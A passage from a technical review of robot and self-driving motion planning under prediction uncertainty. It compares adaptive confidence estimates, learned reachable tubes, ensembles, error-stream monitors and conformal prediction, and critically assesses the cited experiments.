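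The lowest value of β, β_low, also affects how quickly confidence returns. An action that matches the prediction exactly multiplies the odds of β = 1 by 5.8 if the alternative is β = 0.03, but only by 3.7 if it is β = 0.075. Nakamura and Bansal saw this effect in their tests, where confidence fell just as sharply with a higher β_low but took longer to recover.

### From a bell curve to a tube

The planner avoids a forward reachable tube, which contains every state the driver could pass through in the next three seconds. Computing the tube requires limits on the driver's actions, which a bell curve doesn't provide. Nakamura and Bansal therefore keep only a central range of actions that contains a share γ of the probability, which they set to 7.5%.

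That range is very narrow. In the example, it runs from −0.09 to 0.09 m/s² at full confidence and from −0.54 to 0.54 m/s² at β = 0.03. A driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² is outside it even at the lowest confidence. To include that driver, γ would have to be about 40%.

The share is this small because Nakamura and Bansal chose γ so that their tubes resembled earlier forecasts made by random sampling. Random actions partly cancel out, but a tube lets the driver hold the most extreme allowed action for the full three seconds, so it needs a narrower range of actions to produce a similar forecast. This choice limits how much low confidence can widen the tube. An extra 0.54 m/s² over three seconds moves a car 2.4 m farther, and an extra 3 m/s² moves it 13.5 m farther. When confidence collapses, Tian and colleagues' monitor goes back to allowing for everything the car can physically do, whereas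 this one may not.

The limits change with every forecast, and solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again each time would take too long. Nakamura and Bansal instead learn a whole family of tubes in advance with DeepReach, a solver that represents the value function V by a neural network. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, explain the training. The software draws random states and times, and adjusts the network to reduce

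(error in V at the boundary time) + λ × (error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation).

For a forward tube, the boundary time is the start, when V is known. The second term measures how badly the network's output violates the equation, and λ sets its weight. Training therefore needs no solved examples or grid.

To get a family of tubes, the designer adds the quantities that may vary from tube to tube as extra state variables that stay constant over time. For the driver, these are the starting speed and eight limits: the lowest and highest steering rate and acceleration at the start and end of the forecast. Adding the car's position, heading and speed, plus time, gives the network 14 inputs. Grid methods are usually limited to about six dimensions. Checking for a collision took 3.7 milliseconds on average.

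Borquez and colleagues also tried the idea with a simulated walker whose directions follow a bell curve wrapped around a circle and centred on the goal. They allowed the range of directions around the goal that holds 95% of the probability. This range extends a little under 40° either side of the goal when β = 10, and covers almost the whole circle when β is near zero. When the walker went around an obstacle missing from the model, as in the coffee-spill example, β fell, the tube grew, and the robot swerved to keep clear. This was one simulated encounter, so it only illustrates the mechanism.

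### A U-turn and a stop sign

Nakamura and Bansal tested their method on two scenes from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded traffic scenes. The predictor was Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts motion from the road layout and the recent movements of nearby cars. In both scenes a simulated self-driving car approached an intersection at 21 m/s. It stayed in its lane and braked only if its path over the next three seconds crossed the danger zone around the other car's tube.

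In one scene, a driver started from rest in the rightmost lane and made a U-turn, but Trajectron++ predicted that the car would stay still or move off slowly. In the other, Trajectron++ predicted that a car would wait at a stop sign because the neighbouring cars were waiting, but the driver went past the sign.

| | U-turn | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Danger detected with confidence tracking | 52.46 m before the stop line | 47.8 m before the stop line |
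| Danger detected without it | 10.49 m before the stop line | 5.83 m before the stop line |
| Braking with confidence tracking | 4.2 m/s² | 4.61 m/s² |
| Outcome with confidence tracking | Stopped before the line | Stopped before the line |
| Outcome without it | Collision | Collision |

(One figure caption gives 37.3 m for the stop sign, but the braking rate fits 47.8 m.)

In both scenes the warning came two seconds earlier. At 21 m/s, with maximum braking of 10 m/s², the car needs 22 m to stop. A warning about 0.6 seconds earlier would have been enough in the U-turn, and 0.8 seconds earlier at the stop sign, so the result doesn't depend on the exact timing. A simpler remedy, such as always widening the network's forecast by a fixed amount, might therefore have worked too, but the tests don't include one.

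The two scenes show that β can work with a neural predictor and that the tubes can change quickly enough for a moving car, but not how much safer a car would be in ordinary traffic. Nakamura and Bansal looked for rare manoeuvres that the network was likely to predict badly. They then tuned β_low by hand until the car was safe in these same two scenes without being too cautious, so the safe stops are partly due to the tuning. Even if the scenes had been a random sample and the settings fixed beforehand, two successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence.

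A fairer test would keep β_low at 0.03, run the car through the other scenes, and count both collisions and needless braking. Counting needless braking matters because a tube wide enough to contain almost any U-turn will also make the car brake for drivers who are only waiting.

### Whether the learned tubes carry a guarantee

DeepReach produces an approximate tube, and Borquez and colleagues state that they give no formal safety guarantee for theirs. Where the network's V is too high, the tube leaves out states the driver can reach.

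A designer can check a learned tube afterwards by sampling. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, do this for backward reachable tubes. They draw N random states from the region that the network rates as safe, simulate the system from each one, and count the k cases that end in a violation. They then find a share ε for which

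Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, with the sum running from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer violations if a share ε of the region were unsafe. When this probability is at most α, the unsafe share is at most ε with confidence 1 − α. With 1,000 samples, the upper limit on the unsafe share at 95% confidence is 0.3% if there are no violations and about 1.1% if there are five.

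Accepting a few violations can make the certified region much larger. In a problem with three vehicles and nine state variables, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the region by about 45%.

Such a check could in principle cover the solver's error, but the assumed limits are a bigger problem. Even a tube computed without error contains only the motions that stay within those limits, and with γ at 7.5% a driver can easily exceed them. The tubes in the two traffic scenes therefore don't guarantee that the other car will stay inside them.

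### Confidence in a game between drivers

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, use a confidence estimate to choose between two forecasts. A neural network predicts five possible paths for each nearby car without considering how its driver will respond to the robot. A game-theoretic planner then adjusts the probabilities of these paths. In each of ten rounds, every car in turn gives more weight to its paths that work well given what the others are likely to do:

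new weight = old weight × exp(c R).

R is the reward of the path, which is lower if the path leads to a collision or a close pass. The confidence c lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far the game can move the forecast from the network's original. A path with a reward of −1.5 keeps 22% of its weight after one round if c = 1, and 86% if c = 0.1. When c is close to zero, the planner relies on the original forecast and no longer assumes that the other driver will make room.

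The software updates c by comparing the car's observed position with the most likely path from each source:

new c = p_game c / (p_game c + p_net (1 − c)).

Here p_game and p_net are bell-curve densities centred on the positions that the game and the network predicted.

This estimate can become nearly certain even when both forecasts are badly wrong, a weakness that β largely avoids. Suppose c starts at 50% and both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 m. If the game's prediction is 1 m off and the network's is 2 m off, c rises to 82%. If they are 10 m and 11 m off, c rises to 99.997%. Bayes' rule compares only the available explanations, as it did for the person walking to an unlisted door, and here neither explanation is a wide distribution that allows for large errors.

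Distelzweig and colleagues compared results with and without the confidence estimate in 30 difficult lane changes and a set of varied everyday scenes. A neural network controlled the simulated drivers in both sets. The estimate improved the time-to-collision score in both, but much more in the lane changes. This score falls when the cars would soon collide at their current speed and direction. The other scores, including those for collisions, progress and comfort, showed no consistent trend.

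The confidence estimate seems to give the car more margin, but the ablation doesn't show that it prevents crashes. In the lane changes, the complete planner scored 70.03, against 63.40 for a planner that used the same candidate paths but assumed other cars would keep their velocity. In the everyday scenes it did slightly worse, at 86.50 against 89.50. This comparison measures the effect of the whole game, so the gain in lane changes is weak evidence that the confidence estimate helps.

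### Disagreement between networks

β falls only after someone has done something unexpected. A deep ensemble can widen the forecast before that. It consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. They tend to agree in familiar situations and may disagree in unfamiliar ones.

Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use three networks to predict pedestrians. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the planner uses the total:

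total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means.

The first term describes noise in how people move, and the second describes disagreement between the networks. Suppose each network gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If they predict that a person will be 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 m away, the total standard deviation is 0.51 m. If they predict 2, 4 and 6 m, it is 1.7 m.

The disagreement term matters because a network's own variance can stay small when the input is unfamiliar. For this reason, according to *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026), some systems for human-robot collaboration add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. But the networks in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake. If three networks have all learned that cars beside waiting cars usually wait, they would probably make the same prediction for the driver at the stop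 sign. The disagreement term would then add nothing, but β would still fall once the car moved.

In a simulation with 20 recorded pedestrians, a planner that used only the predicted positions collided with a pedestrian. When the planner also used the predicted uncertainty, the robot stayed at least 0.92 m away from pedestrians and took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. This shows that a planner benefits from knowing the uncertainty, but Nayak and Eskandarian don't compare the ensemble with a single network that also predicts a variance, so the benefit of using disagreement among the ensemble's networks remains unknown.

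They also recorded people in a 3 m wide corridor, a setting outside the training data, and had a simulated robot pass them. With two pedestrians, the robot's smallest distance from them was between 0.18 and 0.42 m, depending on how the planner used the uncertainty. The robot sometimes had to back up. The recorded people couldn't react to it.

### When the predicted spread is wrong from the start

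Dividing the network's covariance by β works only if the covariance is reasonable at β = 1. In the example with two values of β, an action raises confidence if it is within 1.9 standard deviations of the prediction. If the network predicts the right spread, about 6% of ordinary actions fall outside that range. If it predicts half the true spread, 34% do, and the robot keeps losing confidence in its predictions for a driver who is behaving normally. If it predicts twice the true spread, even an action three true standard deviations from the prediction raises confidence.

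Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) found in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that such errors are common in pedestrian predictors. They measured how often people's true positions fell inside the predicted regions, and retrained several networks to bring these frequencies closer to what a bell curve implies. For one network in a university scene, the average gap shrank from 13 to 6 percentage points, and the robot's collision rate in 52 simulated runs fell from 29% to 15%. Smaller improvements in calibration often did not benefit the planner.

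Forecasts still need to be checked during use, even with better training. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested a retrained network on places it had not seen in training, its average gap rose from 6 to 15 points. With ordinary training, the gap rose from 11 to 20 points.

### Monitoring the stream of errors

Another way to notice a failing predictor is to record its errors and raise an alarm when they change. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control. After each new error e, the software updates a score:

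S = max(0, previous S + ln(g(e)/f(e))).

Here f is the distribution of errors in normal conditions and g is the distribution after something has gone wrong. The software raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

Bayes' rule would add the same logarithm to the log odds that something has gone wrong, so the score resembles the β update. Unlike that update, the score has a floor at zero, which prevents a long run of good predictions from offsetting later bad ones. Smoothing has a similar but more gradual effect on β.

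Prediction errors also vary in normal traffic. Guo and Su found a low-error and a high-error mode in recordings from three datasets. The high-error mode accounted for 6% to 42% of the errors, depending on the predictor and the place. They therefore estimate the current mode and use a separate threshold for each mode. When the modes switched at random but tended to persist, this cut the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 time steps. The monitor and the predictor together took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 38.7 for a deep ensemble.

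The delays are long for preventing a particular collision. If the software doesn't know in advance what the errors will look like after a failure, detection takes 12.4 steps on average. At two observations a second, as in the nuScenes scenes, that is 6.2 seconds, but the self-driving car had to react within about two seconds. The full error of a three-second forecast is also known only after three seconds, whereas β responds to the driver's next action. An error monitor is better suited to lasting changes, such as snow on the road, because the car could switch to a more cautious mode once the monitor detects them.

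In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) remove the need to specify g. They compare pairs of consecutive errors with the pattern in normal data, and prove an upper bound on the detection delay and a lower bound on the average time between false alarms. In their nuScenes test, a setting that caught 95% of the altered cases also flagged 31% of the normal ones. This is down from 43% with the 2025 method, but a car that became cautious in nearly a third of normal situations would still be hard to use.

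The altered cases are also artificial. Guo and Su created them by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction error. The algorithm as written checks for an alarm only after every 50 errors, or every 25 seconds at two observations a second. They report average delays of about 17 steps, which is hard to reconcile with that interval unless the experiments used the sliding window that the paper mentions in its comparison of computational requirements.

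None of these detectors considers whether an error affects the robot. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts parked cars will turn. The prediction is wrong, but the robot drives past as it would have anyway. But if the network predicts that a stranded truck will move off, the robot may hit it.

Regret measures the harm caused by a prediction error. After recording what people did, the software calculates the probability that the robot's planner would have assigned to each plan if it had been given their actions in advance. Regret is the probability of the best plan minus that of the plan the robot carried out. In simulated driving, retraining on the 23% of the data with the highest regret improved the predictor about as much as retraining on all of it.

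Regret depends on what people did next, so a robot can't compute it in time to use it as a warning. But it could help in choosing β_low, a problem that Nakamura and Bansal left open. A designer could tune β_low on a large set of high-regret encounters and then test it on encounters not used for tuning.

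## Error bounds calibrated on past mistakes

Nakamura and Bansal had to choose β_low by hand because their method doesn't measure how large prediction errors usually are. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, starts with that measurement and uses past errors to construct a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen frequency. It is the main alternative to adaptive β for deciding how wide a forecast should be, and it works with any predictor, from a straight line to a neural network.

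### From 99 errors to a radius

Suppose a robot predicts where a person will be in one second, and its designer wants to draw a circle around the prediction that contains the person 95% of the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. The designer records people on calibration walks, which must be separate from the walks that trained the predictor.
2. The software runs the predictor on each walk and measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
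3. It sorts these errors and picks the pth smallest, where p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here k is the number of errors and δ is the allowed miss rate.
4. During operation, it draws a circle with that radius around each new prediction.

With 99 errors and δ = 5%, p = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.6 m, every circle has a radius of 0.6 m.

The new person's error brings the total to 100. If the new walk is the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. This argument doesn't require a goal set, Q-value or bell curve, but it does require enough data. With only 18 calibration errors, the bound would be the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the region would have to be unlimited.

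The 95% coverage is an average over people. If one person in twenty turns unexpectedly, the circle may contain everyone who walks straight on and nobody who turns. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors in the calibration set, the true coverage of a particular radius typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

### Exchangeability

The argument holds if the errors, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from independent walks by people from the same population in the same setting are exchangeable.

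An error bound calibrated on past mistakes can fail when a person behaves in a new way. Suppose the bound is a circle with a 0.6 m radius around the predicted position, and nobody turned during the calibration walks. A new person then turns left at 1 m/s where the predictor expected them to go straight at the same speed. After one second they are 1.41 m from the predicted position, far outside the circle. If more people start to turn there, perhaps because a door has opened, the circle will miss all of them and its radius will stay the same.

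Successive errors from one walk aren't exchangeable either, because a large error tends to follow another large one. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing errors across separate walks, using only predictions made at the same moment in each walk and for the same later moment.

Their planner keeps the robot away from each predicted position by a safety distance plus the calibrated radius. To cover a task of T time steps, it allows a miss rate of δ/T at each step, so the risks add up to at most δ. With δ = 5% and 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the radius is the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 errors. This limits the risk of the whole task, unlike the largest-risk rule of Fisac and colleagues. A 1% limit over 20 steps would need at least 1,999 calibration walks.

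The guarantee also requires that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step and that the robot doesn't change how people move. In simulated scenes with three pedestrians, everyone stayed inside the predicted regions in 498 of 500 cases, or 99.6%, above the required 95%. Adding up the risks makes the regions wider than necessary.

In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this test, because Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for 30 steps although each run had 60, used the smallest radius they found for each look-ahead time, and let the planner relax the distance constraint.

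### Widening after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability. Their software changes the miss rate it uses after every observation:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ (α − err(t)).

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the rate that sets the region at time t, and γ is the step size. err(t) is 1 if the outcome was outside the region and 0 if it was inside. A miss lowers α(t), which widens the next region, and a hit raises α(t) slightly. With a target of 5%, 19 hits cancel one miss.

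The table applies the rule to the 99 calibration errors, with γ = 0.02 and no new errors added to the list.

| Misses in a row | α(t) | Radius of the next region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 95th smallest error |
| 1 | 3.1% | 97th smallest error |
| 2 | 1.2% | Largest error |
| 3 | −0.7% | Unlimited |

With γ = 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used in their stock price tests, the region would become unlimited only after nine misses. With a larger γ, the region adapts faster but its size fluctuates more.

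An unlimited region can't miss, so α(t) can never fall below −γ. This puts a ceiling on the number of misses, whatever people do:

share of misses over T steps ≤ α + (α(1) + γ) / (γT).

If α(1) is also 5%, the ceiling over 100 steps is 8.5% for γ = 0.02 and 16% for γ = 0.005. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the original one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A robot could therefore meet a 95% target even if its predictions were right for 19 uneventful minutes and wrong for the one minute in which someone crossed its path.

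Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) adapted the rule to planning in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. The error of a two-second forecast is known only after two seconds, so their software keeps a separate miss rate for each look-ahead time and updates it with the errors of older forecasts. They prove the long-run guarantee only for predictions one step ahead.

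Dixit and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. At a 5% miss rate, the drone avoided the frisbee every time the planner had a feasible plan, while keeping only 55% to 64% as much distance as with two other methods. But the planner had a feasible plan in only 80.9% of cases, compared with 90.3% and 97.6% for the other methods, and the success rate excludes the cases without one. They attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when γ is too large.

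*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) directly adjusts how heavily the planner penalises closeness to people, without using regions. The penalty rises when the robot has come closer than a target distance and falls when it has kept farther away. The robot can then ignore uncertainty about people who aren't in its way. Among recorded pedestrians, it reached its goal faster than with adaptive regions at every learning rate tested, although it collided when the rate was too low. The guarantee covers only the average distance to the nearest person, which was set at 2 m, so a robot can meet it and still hit someone.

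### When the plan changes the errors

A robot's own movement can break exchangeability. Calibration walks recorded without a robot don't show how people step aside for one. Recording new walks with the robot present doesn't fully solve this, because the radius calibrated on them changes the robot's plan, and the new plan changes how people move.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, address this circular dependence by recalibrating as the robot drives. The software first plans a path as if its predictions were exact. It then simulates several versions of the next few seconds, in which people with varied goals react to that path, and measures how wrong the predictor would have been. The appropriate quantile of these errors sets a safety radius for each future step, and the planner replans using these radii. The software can repeat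 this cycle, and a penalty on large changes to the path helps the cycle converge.

Huang and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs per setting. The robot and the people moved at up to 1 m/s, and the forecasts covered five steps of 0.25 seconds, with a 5% miss rate at each step. A person should therefore stay inside all five circles at least 75% of the time. The table shows the results with ten people when the robot carried out all five steps before replanning. The interaction-aware version used three cycles with eight simulations each.

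| Method | Goal reached without collision | Coverage | Time to goal | Time in people's upcoming path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive avoidance, no forecast | 99% | – | 17.5 s | 26% |
| Fixed regions | 99% | 85% | 11.4 s | 17% |
| Adaptive regions | 98% | 91% | 11.7 s | 16% |
| Interaction-aware regions | 98% | 93% | 11.1 s | 15% |

(The adaptive version here counts a miss whenever anyone leaves their region.)

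Recalibration clearly improved coverage, but there is no sign that it prevented collisions. When the robot replanned after every step, the success rate was 100% with fixed regions and 97% with interaction-aware ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Coverage in this setting was highest with adaptive regions, at 96%, but the robot took 13.0 seconds to reach its goal with adaptive regions, compared with 11.3 seconds with interaction-aware ones.

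The paper's safety theorem applies only if the cycle converges, meaning that the final path causes the same human behaviour as the one before it. The theorem's lower limit on the probability of a safe plan is 1 − αNT, where N is the number of people and T the number of steps. For ten people, five steps and α = 5%, the limit is −150%, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the tested setting. A 95% guarantee would require α = 0.1%, and therefore much wider regions.

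The simulated people also followed the same avoidance rule, ORCA, in calibration and in testing. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why one cycle was enough, and they expect to need more cycles with real people. They have not tried the method on a real robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also alternates between changing the robot's behaviour and recalibrating, using a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand adversarial shifts.

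### Results from 2026

Large regions can freeze a robot just as a diffuse occupancy forecast can. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulated 10 by 10 m area. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, a planner that used Dixit and colleagues' method took 102 seconds on average and had a 0% success rate.

CoCoNav took 39 seconds and reached the goal in time in 90% of the runs. It treats the regions as a penalty while it plans, then checks the finished plan against them. If the plan fails, it checks a list of slower and stopping manoeuvres, and brakes if none passes. Its theorem counts the moments when no manoeuvre passed as possible violations. The theorem also includes an allowance for the adaptation itself. This allowance shrinks slowly and, with the relevant constant set to 1, is still 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

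In a separate comparison with eight people moving in random directions, the new calibration raised the success rate (the share of trials in which the robot reached its goal in time) from 20% to 100%, but the collision rate was 20%, compared with 10% for the older method. Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, so the collision figures are too uncertain to rank the methods, though the gain in speed is much clearer. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot but give no collision or success rates for it.

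Prediction errors are often larger along one direction than across it, so a circular region has to grow in every direction to cover them. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) use ellipses that stretch in the direction of past errors, and an adaptive rule sets their size. They trained a robot with people who walked at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s, then tested it with groups that crossed its path at about 1.8 m/s. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives the results for forecasts one step ahead.

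| Time in the run | Coverage, circles | Coverage, ellipses | Area, circles | Area, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88% | 88% | 0.10 m² | 0.09 m² |
| 10 s | 52% | 74% | 1.07 m² | 0.56 m² |
| 20 s | 91% | 90% | 2.06 m² | 0.45 m² |

Both kinds of region eventually recovered, but in many runs this happened too late, because the robot with ellipses finished a run in only about 17 seconds on average. The collision rate with ellipses was 21.4%, compared with 2.2% in the familiar conditions. With circles it was 25.5%. Li and colleagues also cap the size of the regions so that the robot can keep moving, so the usual coverage guarantee no longer holds.

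### One turn, two methods

Suppose a person walks north at 1 m/s towards a distant printer in the goal set, then turns west towards a door that isn't in the set. The conformal methods in this comparison use a predictor that also expects the person to go to the printer.

| | Adaptive β | Fixed conformal region | Adaptive conformal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Goal set, Q-values, candidate values of β | Predictor and comparable recorded walks | Predictor, step size and some past errors |
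| Response to the turn | After one step | None | After one miss, later for longer forecasts |
| Wider forecast | Nearly random steps from the person's current position | Unchanged | Larger circle around the predicted position |
| What is guaranteed | A collision probability that is right only if the model is | Coverage over many exchangeable walks | Average coverage over time |

β reacts faster, because a single sidestep is enough to widen the forecast for every future moment at once. The adaptive region for two seconds ahead has to wait for old forecasts to fail. One second after the turn, the newest two-second error is 1.41 m. The full error of 2.83 m appears only after another second, when the person has already walked 2 m towards the door.

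The circle is also centred in the wrong place, 2 m north of the turn. It therefore needs a radius of 2.83 m to reach someone 2 m west of the turn, which gives it an area of 25 m². The forward reachable set for the same two seconds is a disc of 12.6 m². A planner can ignore any part of the circle outside that disc, because the person can't get there. In *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023) apply the same restriction to cars. They calibrate limits on a driver's steering and acceleration, then compute a reachable tube that contains only positions the car can reach within those limits.

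A circle that contains the person has a clear advantage over the β forecast because the planner avoids the whole circle equally, including places where the nearly random forecast gives a probability too low for the planner to avoid them. Conformal prediction also lets the designer choose a better predictor. For example, one that assumes people keep their current direction would be wrong at the turn and right again a step later.

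None of the guarantees protects the robot at the moment the person turns. This walk may be among the 5% that a fixed region is allowed to miss, and the adaptive rule permits misses while it adjusts. The 1% limit in confidence-aware planning depends on a model that doesn't fit what the person just did. For a sudden turn, I expect β's faster reaction to matter more than a long-run average, while calibrated regions are better suited to a lasting change, such as a new door that many people use.

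### Combining and comparing them

The two methods can be combined, because conformal prediction can calibrate a confidence-aware forecast. For each of 99 calibration walks, the software would record the probability that the forecast gave to the grid cell where the person went. The fifth-lowest of these probabilities would be the cut-off, and the predicted region would include every cell with at least that probability. Over exchangeable walks, the region would contain the person 95% of the time even if the noisy-rational model were wrong, and its shape would still change with β.

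Direct evidence on which method is safer is hard to find. Dixit and colleagues call the Bayesian methods heuristic, and Guo and colleagues note that these methods work well only while their model remains representative. Neither group tests a planner with adaptive β, nor do Lindemann and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, or Li and colleagues. Muthali and colleagues present their calibrated limits as an alternative to the bell curves of Nakamura and Bansal, so their design is the closest match.

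A first comparison could use the 48 recorded walks from the drone experiment. The designer would tune adaptive β and an adaptive conformal region on other walks to give similar flight times, then have the same planner fly around each person with each method. The walks with the coffee spill and the unlisted third goal would show which forecast keeps the drone farther away just after someone deviates from the model.
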